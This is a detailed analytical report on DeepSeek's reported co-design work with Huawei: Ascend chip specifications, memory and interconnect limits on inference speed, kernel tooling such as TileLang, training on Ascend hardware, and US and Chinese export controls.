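The collaboration is plausible because both companies have a reason for it. Shan and Patel argued that Huawei has no frontier AI lab to prove its chips can train and run leading models, while DeepSeek has the models but can't buy enough computing power.

### DeepSeek's published requests on number formats

DeepSeek had publicly told chip makers what it wanted before the October 2026 reports. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek fitted the V3 model to Nvidia's H800 chip and what it would change in future hardware. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, co-wrote the paper. It is the best public guide to what DeepSeek might be asking of Huawei, although it is 17 months older than The Information's report and mostly concerns problems with Nvidia's hardware.

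Some of the requests concern number formats. A chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits, because it can move and multiply more numbers at once. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in FP8, a format that uses eight bits per number. Eight bits allow at most 256 values, so the engineers divided the numbers into groups and gave each group its own scaling factor, so that one unusually large number reduces precision only within its group. For the model's intermediate results, each group had 128 numbers.

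Extra data transfers slowed this method on the H800. The chip's matrix units had to send partial results to its general-purpose cores, which applied the scaling factors. Zhao and colleagues asked for matrix units that apply the factors themselves, and cited Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips as a good example. Nvidia had announced Blackwell in March 2024, before DeepSeek released V3, so at least one chip maker was already moving in this direction.

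They also wanted the matrix units to add more precisely. Multiplying matrices means adding up long series of products. The H800 lines up FP8 products in groups of 32 and keeps only 13 binary digits after the point. If the largest product is 1 and the other 31 are 0.0001 each, the correct sum is 1.0031. But 0.0001 is less than $2^{-13}$, about 0.00012, so the chip drops all 31 and gets 1.

Errors like this can make large-model training unstable. Zhao and colleagues asked for 32-bit precision in the running total, or a setting that lets programmers choose the precision. More precise adders take up space on the chip, so a chip maker benefits from knowing how much precision a model needs. DeepSeek can supply evidence of this. In trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, its FP8 method, with more precise addition and grouped scaling, lost less than 0.25% in accuracy compared with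 a 16-bit format.

The Ascend 950DT already comes close to meeting one of these requests. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists MXFP8 and MXFP4 among the chip's formats, and in both formats, small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. DeepSeek's paper is unlikely to be the reason Huawei added them, because the 950PR, which uses the same computing die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), was in volume production by early 2026, less than a year after the paper came out. Support for a format doesn't guarantee precise addition, so DeepSeek may still want changes to how the chip adds numbers.

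### Memory and the speed of one answer

For a single user, memory usually limits the speed of an answer more than arithmetic does. To produce a token, the chip must read every weight the token uses. If it works on one request at a time, its speed $R$ in tokens per second has a ceiling:

$$R \le \frac{M}{N \times b}$$

Here $M$ is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, $N$ is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token), and $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter.

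V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so at one byte per parameter, the chip reads 37 gigabytes (GB) for every token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Huawei's memory bandwidth figures as 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) for the 950PR and 4 TB/s for the 950DT. At those bandwidths, the 950PR can generate at most $1{,}600/37 \approx 43$ tokens per second, and the 950DT at most $4{,}000/37 \approx 108$. The table also includes V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters.

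| Model and storage | Data read per token | Ceiling on the 950PR | Ceiling on the 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, one byte per parameter | 37 GB | 43 tokens per second | 108 tokens per second |
| V4-Pro, one byte per parameter | 49 GB | 33 tokens per second | 82 tokens per second |
| V4-Pro, half a byte per parameter | 24.5 GB | 65 tokens per second | 163 tokens per second |

The two chips use the same computing die, so the difference between these ceilings comes entirely from memory. V4-Pro needs about two operations per active parameter, or 98 billion per token, which the 950DT can do in about 0.1 milliseconds at its FP8 speed. Reading the weights takes about 12 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, and making them faster would barely help.

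Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for the stage of inference in which the chip processes the user's prompt. The chip can process many of the prompt's tokens together, reading each weight from memory once and using it for all of them, so slower memory matters less. Huawei intends the 950DT for generating the answer and for training.

These ceilings are idealized, because neither chip can hold the whole model. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters need 13 of the 128 GB 950PR or 12 of the 144 GB 950DT. They would need 17 of the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which Huawei lists with the same bandwidth. Several chips reading their parts of the weights at once can exceed the ceiling for one chip, but they have to exchange results at every layer.

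Software can raise the limit too. V3 has an extra module that predicts one token further ahead, and the main model checks the prediction. DeepSeek found that 80–90% of these predictions were right and that the model produced tokens 1.8 times as fast. A chip designer who knows that DeepSeek's models will work this way can plan for a different balance between memory and arithmetic.

Bandwidth is a promising area for Huawei to work on. Epoch AI calculated that, assuming prices of roughly $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 can do about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Zhao and colleagues suggested stacking memory directly on the processor, which would give very high bandwidth but limit memory capacity to what fits in the stack.

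### Sparse attention

The model stores a record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache. With ordinary attention, the chip must read the whole cache for each new token, so long conversations add to its work. DeepSeek compressed V3's cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. At 100,000 tokens the cache still takes up 7 GB, which lowers V3's maximum speed on the 950DT from 108 to about 91 tokens per second.

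With sparse attention, the model uses only some of the earlier tokens. If it selected 2,000 of the 100,000, the chip would read about 0.14 GB of the record, and the ceiling would return to almost 108. The real gain would be smaller because selecting tokens takes some computation, and because the selected records are scattered around the memory, which delivers data fastest in long continuous stretches.

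A chip could support sparse attention with circuits that rank tokens quickly and fetch many small pieces of data at once. Zhao and colleagues did not ask for such circuits, and mentioned sparse attention only as a promising line of research. But DeepSeek began using it in its V3.2 models later in 2025, so the company now has more reason to ask for them. If Huawei adds these circuits, it risks DeepSeek switching to another method before the chip is ready.

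### Links between chips

DeepSeek, for example, adapted its V3 model to suit Nvidia's H800 chip. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia had reduced the speed of the H800's links within a server from 900 to 400 GB per second, and the links between servers were slower still. DeepSeek spread V3's 256 experts over groups of eight servers and restricted each token to experts on at most four of them, so the token's data crossed the links between servers at most four times instead of eight.

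When DeepSeek used the H800, it could change only its model, because the chip was already finished. If The Information is right, DeepSeek can now ask Huawei to change the hardware as well.

Zhao and colleagues asked for a separate processor to move data, because up to 20 of the H800's processor blocks were doing this during training instead of computing. They also wanted a single network to replace the separate ones inside and between servers, and they mentioned Huawei's interconnect, Unified Bus, as one new approach. DeepSeek's engineers were therefore already paying attention to Huawei's network designs in 2025.

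They also calculated how links limit the speed of an answer. In their example, each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts. The data takes about 7,000 bytes per token and expert on the way out and twice that on the way back. At 50 GB per second, one exchange lasts

$$\frac{3 \times 32 \times 9 \times 7{,}000}{50 \times 10^9} \approx 121 \text{ microseconds.}$$

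DeepSeek alternates between two batches, which doubles the time per layer, and V3 has 61 layers. Generating a token therefore takes at least 14.76 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB per second links in Nvidia's GB200 racks, the theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens per second.

Huawei lists 1 TB/s per chip for its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips. The same formula gives a limit of about 1,350 tokens per second, but the comparison is too favorable to Huawei. The 1 TB/s figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network, and according to Epoch AI, data for a distant chip must pass through several stages that may be congested. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can communicate at full speed at the same time.

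Wider links are not always worthwhile, either. V4-Pro's expert layers need only one byte for every 6,144 operations. The 950DT can do about $10^{15}$ FP8 operations per second, so a 1 TB/s link supplies one byte for every 1,000 operations, about six times what those layers need.

A busy service that handles large batches might therefore do just as well with narrower links, if the network delivered its stated speed. Huawei could then use the saved space and power for something else. Wide links still help when individual users need very fast answers, because there is too little computing to keep the chips busy during transfers. DeepSeek knows what mix of work its own service handles, which may be among the most useful things it can tell Huawei.

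### Huawei's roadmap and the time a design takes

Huawei presented its roadmap in a keynote at a 2026 conference on circuits and systems. The table combines Epoch AI's dates and specifications.

| Date | Product | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | Ascend 950PR | 128 GB of memory, 1.6 TB/s |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 144 GB of memory, 4 TB/s |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 linked chips |
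| Fourth quarter of 2027 | Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Up to 15,488 linked chips |
| Fourth quarter of 2028 | Ascend 970 | 14.4 TB/s and about four times the 950's computing performance |
| 2030 | First Ascend chip with "LogicFolding" | Computing circuits stacked in layers |

The reported 960DT deliveries in early 2027 are hard to reconcile with this schedule, because they would come about nine months before the Atlas 960 and only a few months after the 950DT. Chips can ship well before a complete system, as the 950PR did, but the DT version came last in the 950 generation. The first 960DT deliveries may therefore be test samples, or the reported date may be wrong.

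A request from DeepSeek takes years to affect a product because chip design happens in stages. Architects first decide what the chip must do and how to divide its area among arithmetic, memory and links. Engineers then describe the circuits in code, test them in simulation and lay them out. Once they send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out, changes become slow and expensive. The chip can still fail its first tests, as The Next Web pointed out. Engineers may then have to correct the design and wait for a new batch.

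Epoch AI allows five months between the start of production and a finished chip. If Huawei delivers the 960DT between January and March 2027, production had to start between August and October 2026. Huawei had therefore probably fixed the design before The Information published its report. DeepSeek could have influenced the main circuits of the 960DT only if the collaboration began much earlier. It could more plausibly make large changes to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028.

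Smaller changes can come later. Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different core counts, memory capacities and cache sizes, though they thought some were probably simulations or test versions. DeepSeek could influence which variants Huawei mass-produces without asking for a new computing die, and the software can change even after the chips ship.

Because of the long delay, Huawei also has to guess what future models will need. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the V4 preview in April 2026, so its main models can change more than once while a chip is in development. DeepSeek's unreleased research may therefore be more valuable to Huawei than its published models. Epoch AI argued that working with Chinese labs could give Huawei earlier insight into new model architectures, but considered this exchange to be at an early stage.

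Huawei also has other customers to consider. The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PR chips before V4 came out. They planned to offer V4 through their cloud services, so a chip that suits DeepSeek's models would probably suit them. But they also develop their own models, which might run less efficiently on a chip highly specialized for DeepSeek's.

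### Co-design in the United States

American companies have co-designed chips and models for years. Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, since the mid-2010s, and trains its Gemini models on them. Its chip designers and model developers work for the same company, so they can probably share plans more freely than DeepSeek and Huawei do.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that it would design its own chips and that the American chip company Broadcom would help develop and deploy them. OpenAI said this would let it build what it had learned from its models into the hardware. Anthropic has also held talks with Samsung about manufacturing a custom chip, according to The Information.

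Anthropic's work with Amazon is probably the closest parallel to DeepSeek's reported work with Huawei, because in both cases a model developer advises a separate company that designs and supplies the chips. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon's chip designers on future generations of Trainium, Amazon's line of AI chips.

Nvidia also learns from its customers. Leading AI developers push its chips to their limits and find the bottlenecks, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia can then adjust its software and its next generation of chips. It also suggests that Chinese labs might share more about their models with Huawei than closed Western labs would with a supplier, partly because the Chinese labs already publish so much.

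The reported collaboration is fairly normal for the industry, though closer than most supplier-customer relationships. DeepSeek has an additional reason to collaborate because US export controls limit its access to Nvidia's best chips, which American developers can buy while they wait for custom ones. According to EconoTimes, DeepSeek is also still looking for ways to obtain Nvidia's advanced processors.

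## Running and training DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips

DeepSeek already uses Huawei's current Ascend chips to answer users' questions. A team that included Huawei has also post-trained a DeepSeek model on Ascend chips. There is no good public evidence that anyone has pre-trained a DeepSeek model on these chips, but DeepSeek reportedly plans to do so for the first time with V5.

### Inference on Ascend since January 2025

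Ascend chips have run DeepSeek's models since R1 became famous. Cailian Press's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) bases its account on a book by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University. On January 28, 2025, Huawei's leadership told its cloud division to support DeepSeek quickly. By the second day of the Lunar New Year, the two companies had V3 and R1 running on more than 3,000 Ascend chips in a Huawei data center.

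That was Huawei's own cloud service, which ran the downloaded weights. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao et al., 2025) describes how the service worked later that year. The service used groups of 384 Ascend 910C chips and split each model into parts, such as attention and the expert layers, that could run on different chips. Huawei served several other Chinese developers' models this way, including Kimi and Qwen.

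Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) reported in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that Huawei chips had handled part of DeepSeek's API traffic since the day V4 came out in April. According to Cailian Press, DeepSeek wrote on its API page that a shortage of high-end computing power limited V4-Pro, and that it expected to cut the model's price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume.

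The best figures come from two hours of live-service data that DeepSeek published on December 1, along with the code that runs V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at roughly 138 tokens per second. The wait was short partly because DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of the input, as in a long conversation where only the last message is new.

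*DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also published a median wait of 205 milliseconds for an unnamed rival system. The published code leaves out the system that stores processed input and the one that balances load between copies of the model, so another company would have to build its own versions to match these figures.

According to a leaked transcript, parts of which Momentum Works published, Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimated that the Huawei chips could process 3.1–4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 11–17 trillion if most requests went to V4-Flash. Cunningham put demand from DeepSeek's API and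 business customers at 3–10 trillion tokens a day. The Huawei chips could therefore plausibly handle most of that demand, though this doesn't show that they do. The free chatbot would add to the load.

Liang also said DeepSeek's total computing power was equivalent to roughly 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. An Ascend 950 does about half as many FP8 operations per second as an H100, so 16,000 of them would equal about 8,000 H100s by that measure. If Liang's total included the whole Huawei allocation, that was about 40% of DeepSeek's computing power in mid-2026. Most of the rest presumably came from Nvidia chips.

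### Why software ties developers to Nvidia

Programmers make kernels fast by fitting them to one chip's details, such as how much data its fast memory holds and how its cores share work. The Ascend 950 has Cube cores for matrix multiplication and Vector cores for most other arithmetic, and each kind can run its own program. On an Nvidia chip, a single processor block does both jobs. An engineer moving a kernel from Nvidia to Huawei therefore has to translate the commands and also divide the work differently.

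Developers also depend on years of other people's code. Two inference frameworks, vLLM and SGLang, run much of the world's open-weight AI, and both usually support a new model on Nvidia's chips first.

V4's release showed how much software matters. Shan and colleagues tested V4-Pro from the first day, when both frameworks could already run it on Nvidia's chips. On the MI355X, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, it at first produced only one or two tokens per second for each user, which is slower than most people read. AMD's engineers raised the chip's throughput more than a hundredfold within about a month, mainly by replacing generic fallback code with proper kernels. The hardware did not change, so nearly all of the initial problem was software.

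Huawei did better than AMD. Its CANN software supported V4 on the day the model was released, whereas only Nvidia's software had worked when V3 and R1 came out. Huawei made CANN open source in August 2025 to attract developers, and its engineers now try to have kernels and instructions ready when a Chinese company releases a model.

Even Nvidia has to do new work to support each model. TensorRT-LLM, one of its programs for running models, had a kernel written for an internal width of 4,096, while V4-Pro's is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that caught the mismatch but didn't fix the kernel, so for more than a week the program produced garbage when it ran V4-Pro.

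DeepSeek may have tried to use this dependence against American chipmakers. Before V4's release, The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that the chipmakers had not received the model in advance. If so, Nvidia's customers lost very little, since V4-Pro worked for them on the first day.

### The tools of September 30

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published support for Huawei's Ascend chips for six programming tools. Cailian Press reported that these correspond one-to-one with the tools DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia's chips. In April, DeepSeek had published only the Nvidia version of its fused kernel for the expert layers.

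| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| TileLang | Turns a fairly short description of an operation into a kernel for a particular chip |
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices, which is most of a model's arithmetic |
| DeepEP | Sends each token to the chips that hold its experts and brings the results back |
| TileKernels | Supplies ready-made kernels, written in TileLang, for other steps in the model |
| FlashMLA | Computes attention, in which the model draws on its stored record of earlier tokens |
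| DeepSelect | Probably picks the highest-scoring items from a list, as sparse attention must when it chooses which earlier tokens to read |

To make this possible, Huawei had to give TileLang's developers access to the chip's low-level instructions and to Ascend C, its programming interface for writing kernels. Huawei and DeepSeek also designed a system of 128 linked Ascend 950 chips. According to AsiaOne, they optimized it for both computing and communication.

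Of the six, TileLang matters most to the question of separate stacks because programmers can use it to write kernels that DeepSeek did not anticipate. The other five mainly help with models built like DeepSeek's.

### How one kernel can serve two kinds of chip

Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two matrices, and the result has 1,792 rows and 2,048 columns. The chip's fast memory is too small to hold everything, so the programmer divides the result into square tiles, 128 numbers on a side. That makes 14 × 16 = 224 tiles. In TileLang, the instructions for each tile are roughly:

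- copy the next slices of the two input matrices into fast memory
- multiply them and add the product to a running total
- repeat until no slices are left, then write out the finished tile.

These steps apply to almost any AI chip, and the compiler fills in the details for each one. For Nvidia, it assigns the steps to threads inside a processor block and uses the block's matrix units. For Ascend, it assigns the multiplication to a Cube core and any other arithmetic to the Vector cores, and makes each wait for the other when necessary.

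The programmer still has to adjust kernel settings such as tile size for each chip, but the description of the operation can stay the same. The Ascend 950PR that SemiAnalysis tested has 28 Cube cores, which finish 224 tiles in exactly eight rounds. Nvidia's H800 has 132 processor blocks and takes two rounds, but 40 blocks sit idle in the second, wasting about 15% of the chip's capacity over the two rounds. Another tile size might suit the H800 better and the Ascend worse.

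AMD's work on V4 shows both the value and the limits of such a language. Its engineers first used TileLang to replace slow fallback code for attention. On May 19, they moved one of those kernels to Triton, a similar language, in an update that again made the model much faster. DeepSeek seems to have run into limits too. Shan and Patel link to separate Ascend repositories for DeepGEMM and DeepEP, the tools for matrix multiplication and communication between chips, which depend heavily on the hardware. Each of the other four tools has a single repository for both platforms.

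DeepSeek presented TileLang as a step toward separation from Nvidia. Its announcement called for "independent, self-controlled GPU software ecosystems" and described the language as simpler than CUDA. But TileLang's portability makes it easier both to leave Nvidia and to return. The code DeepSeek published in December still supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suggests the company has not given up on them entirely.

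So the tools mainly make switching easier, though most of the switching will probably be from Nvidia to Huawei. Few American developers have any Ascend chips to switch to. Chinese companies already have a reason to leave Nvidia, since they can't count on buying its best chips. The work of rewriting software was one of the main things holding them back, and AI coding tools are also reducing that work. Ben Bajarin, who heads the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to make software run well on a chip from months to weeks.

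If DeepSeek began publishing kernels only for Ascend, or releasing the Nvidia versions months late, that would be better evidence of separation.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of the Ascend 950PR

Shan and Patel measured the Ascend 950PR's memory read delay using pointer chasing, in which each read returns the address of the next. The chip can't begin a read until the previous one has finished, so the average time per read shows the delay without scheduling hiding any of it.

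They divided the work into blocks and gradually added more. Each read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks, 182 with 56, and 391 with 64. The chip has 56 Vector cores, two for each of its 28 Cube cores, so the last eight of the 64 blocks apparently had to wait for a second round.

Shan and Patel used the same method to work out the chip's layout. They ran the test on each core separately, over a 128-mebibyte stretch of memory, and compared the timings. The cores fell into two groups, which match the two pieces of silicon inside the chip. Shan and Patel then kept one core busy while timing another, to see which cores slowed each other down and therefore shared resources.

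These results are useful to people who write kernels, because a core receives data sooner when it is stored nearby. They are a poor guide to how fast the chip runs a model, which depends much more on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

Shan and Patel also explained that the chip has so many versions because only some of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specifications. Huawei pairs weaker memory with weaker processors and sells the results as lower versions. Nvidia sorts only its processors this way. For programmers, chips called "Ascend 950" may therefore have different numbers of cores, and a tile size that fills 28 cores exactly may fit another version badly.

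They predict that DeepSeek will "likely be primarily using Huawei's stack" in 2028 or even 2027, and describe Huawei's software as already mature. The forecast rests more on the September tools and the pressure to build an all-Chinese system than on the memory tests. It looks quite likely for inference, and the December figures, published six weeks later, support it. For training, it depends on a step DeepSeek has not yet taken in public.

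### The post-training run of June 2026

The June run on V4-Pro was the first publicized sign that Ascend chips could do more than inference for a DeepSeek model of this size. Huawei carried it out with the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Feng reported that the Shenzhen government announced the run in a social media post on June 5. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper that followed in July, covers post-training the V4 family on Ascend systems.

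DeepSeek is not on the list of partners. The team could start from the published weights, so the run shows what Huawei and its partners can do with a DeepSeek model, but not which chips DeepSeek uses for its own post-training.

The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. Many developers save memory by training only a small add-on to a model. In full training, a common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter: the weight, the correction to it, a more precise copy, and two running averages that smooth the corrections. For V4-Pro that comes to

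$$1.6 \times 10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bytes} \approx 25.6 \text{ terabytes,}$$

or the whole memory of 200 Ascend 910C chips before any intermediate results. The cluster had at least 1,000 chips, so it had enough room, but the chips had to exchange corrections constantly. The Shenzhen post compared inference to a one-way road and training to one with flyovers and loops, which multiplied the demands on computing and communication several times.

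According to Feng, the post does not give the run's speed, how often it failed, or whether the model improved. The post therefore shows that the method works on Huawei's chips, but not that it is efficient.

Pre-training would be far beyond a cluster of this size. A common estimate of the operations needed is

$$6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, this gives about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Cunningham estimated that a slightly larger job would take 1.7 million chip-days on chips like the Ascend 910B. The 910C is about twice as powerful, so 1,000 of them would need more than two years.

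DeepSeek may well use Ascend chips for much of its own post-training, though. In reinforcement learning, most of the time goes to inference, in which the model generates answers for other software to score.

### What DeepSeek pre-trained its models on

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, as Tom's Hardware noted. The evidence on V4 is less direct. In February 2026, two months before the V4 preview, a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). If it did, the absence of Nvidia traces in V4 would not show whether Nvidia chips were used.

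Others credited Huawei, including Tom's Hardware, which wrote in April that DeepSeek had avoided Nvidia by training V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei had announced that its chips supported V4, and Gordon (2026) likewise reported "full support" in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. But support for a finished model only means that the chips can run it. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, and Cunningham pointed out that Huawei never specified which stage.

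The November reports about V5 are another reason to doubt that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips. They present pre-training on Ascend as a first for DeepSeek and say the company had previously used the chips mainly for inference. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, although the most specific public claim comes from one unnamed official with an interest in showing that China still depends on American hardware.

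| Model | Pre-training | Post-training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia, and Ascend on Huawei's cloud |
| V4 | Probably Nvidia | Possibly some Ascend at DeepSeek; Ascend 910C in the separate June run | Nvidia and Ascend |
| V5 | Ascend, reportedly planned | Unknown | Unknown |

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had used Nvidia chips for training instead.

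Training is much harder than inference, partly because the chips have to work in step. If each of 50,000 chips fails once every five years on average, one of them fails about every 53 minutes. A failure during inference interrupts a few users' answers, but a failure during training can stop the whole cluster, which then has to restart from its last saved state. Slow links, compiler faults and rounding errors can also interrupt or spoil a training run.

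Training also uses more arithmetic, where Nvidia's lead is larger. Cunningham estimated that one Nvidia GB300 does the inference work of about three Ascend 950DTs but the training work of eight to ten.

The strongest evidence that these problems are manageable comes from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, which announced in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat 2.0 also has 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan did not name the chips, but it wrote that they had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham thought they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar, and estimated that the final run took about 33 days.

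Meituan reported that it never had to repeat any part of the training. Cunningham found the account technically feasible and consistent, though Meituan did not disclose how much of the chips' capacity it used or how much time it lost to failures. LongCat 2.0 performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. Chinese chips can evidently pre-train a very large model, but no one has yet shown that they can pre-train a frontier model.

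### The plan for V5

Several people in the industry told Cailian Press in early November that DeepSeek plans to pre-train V5 on Ascend chips. Another Chinese outlet, Caiwen, reported more specifically that DeepSeek will use the Ascend 950 and aim for 2027. 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), an AI-written summary, repeated Caiwen's claim the same day. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has publicly confirmed the reports, though Huawei said in September that it expected customers to use its AI systems widely for training in 2027.

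Whether DeepSeek has enough chips depends on how large V5 is. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a strong recent model, in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). By the same estimate, the 16,000 Huawei chips that Liang mentioned would need about five months, or two months for a model of V4-Pro's size. Those chips could not serve users during training. DeepSeek will need many more chips to train a V5 much larger than V4 while keeping its service running.

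Liang reportedly told investors that training a model to match the largest American ones would take far more chips, about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. That assumes four Huawei chips can replace one Nvidia chip, a ratio Cunningham considered reasonable for inference but much too favorable to Huawei for training. At eight to ten Huawei chips per Nvidia chip, training would require 400,000–500,000 Ascend 950s.

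Even a successful run wouldn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek had developed V5 without Nvidia. Developers first test designs and data on many smaller models, and Cunningham estimated that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the project's computing. DeepSeek could do those experiments on the Nvidia chips it already has, run the final pre-training on Ascend, and truthfully announce a model trained on Huawei's hardware.

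## Export controls by both governments

How soon DeepSeek can train V5 on Ascend chips depends partly on how many Huawei can make. US limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China bring Huawei customers, but US limits on chipmaking machines and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The Chinese government presses companies to buy Chinese chips, and in October 2026 it also proposed controls on the AI technology that Chinese companies send abroad.

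### What Nvidia and AMD may sell to China

The US Commerce Department first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions of its chips, such as the H800, and a year later the department restricted those too. Nvidia then made the H20, which has fast memory but much less computing power. Since 2025 the policy has reversed several times.

| Date | Decision |
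|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires licenses for the H20 and AMD's MI308, which halts sales |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdraws the AI Diffusion Framework, a January rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries |
| July–August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 and MI308 in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government |
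| January 2026 | The Commerce Department turns the H200 decision into a rule |

Under the January rule, officials review license applications case by case if the chip stays below two limits. For more powerful chips, they presume that the answer is no. One limit is on total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = T \times b,$$

where $T$ is the number of operations per second, in trillions, and $b$ is the number of bits in each number the chip works on. TPP must be below 21,000, and memory bandwidth must be below 6.5 terabytes per second (TB/s).

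The H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s. Both figures are under the limits, so it qualifies. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

Sellers must also show that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. For each product, the total performance of chips shipped to China can't exceed half that of chips shipped to American customers. In October, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) still described American policy as case-by-case review and as a way to keep high-end chips from China.

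The rule lets Chinese companies apply for a chip with about twice the processing performance of Huawei's Ascend 950, which has a TPP of about 8,000. This seems a poor way to separate the two countries' hardware. If American officials granted many licenses and Beijing allowed the purchases, Chinese developers would have a good reason to keep writing for CUDA, though on chips at least a generation old.

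American measures against Chinese hardware push more clearly toward separation. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export law. It soon softened the press release to a warning about risks, but Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* notes that the guidance itself did not change. A data center in Malaysia or the Gulf that installs Ascend chips therefore takes a legal risk even if no American company is involved.

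The Federal Communications Commission also plans to restrict imports of new Chinese data center equipment, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from an agency in Shenzhen. 荣 mentions planned limits on optical modules, which link servers, and on server power systems. An American data center full of Nvidia chips may still depend on Chinese components like these.

### How the equipment and memory controls limit Huawei

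The controls on chipmaking have been steadier than those on finished chips. They limit Ascend production at several points.

Since 2020, American rules have barred foreign manufacturers that use American technology from making Huawei's chips without a license. The rules cut Huawei off from Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, so Huawei relies mainly on China's SMIC.

SMIC in turn can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that use light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes some layers several times, lining up each exposure with the last. This takes more machine time per wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many dies, and adds chances for error. SMIC therefore finishes fewer wafers, and fewer of the dies on them work.

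In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. The restrictions include sales by the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, which together with Micron make nearly all HBM. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is developing its own HBM, but the equipment controls also cover machines it needs.

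Ignoring packaging, the number of two-die chips that Huawei can make is roughly

$$\min\left(\frac{W \times n \times y}{2},\ \frac{S}{k}\right),$$

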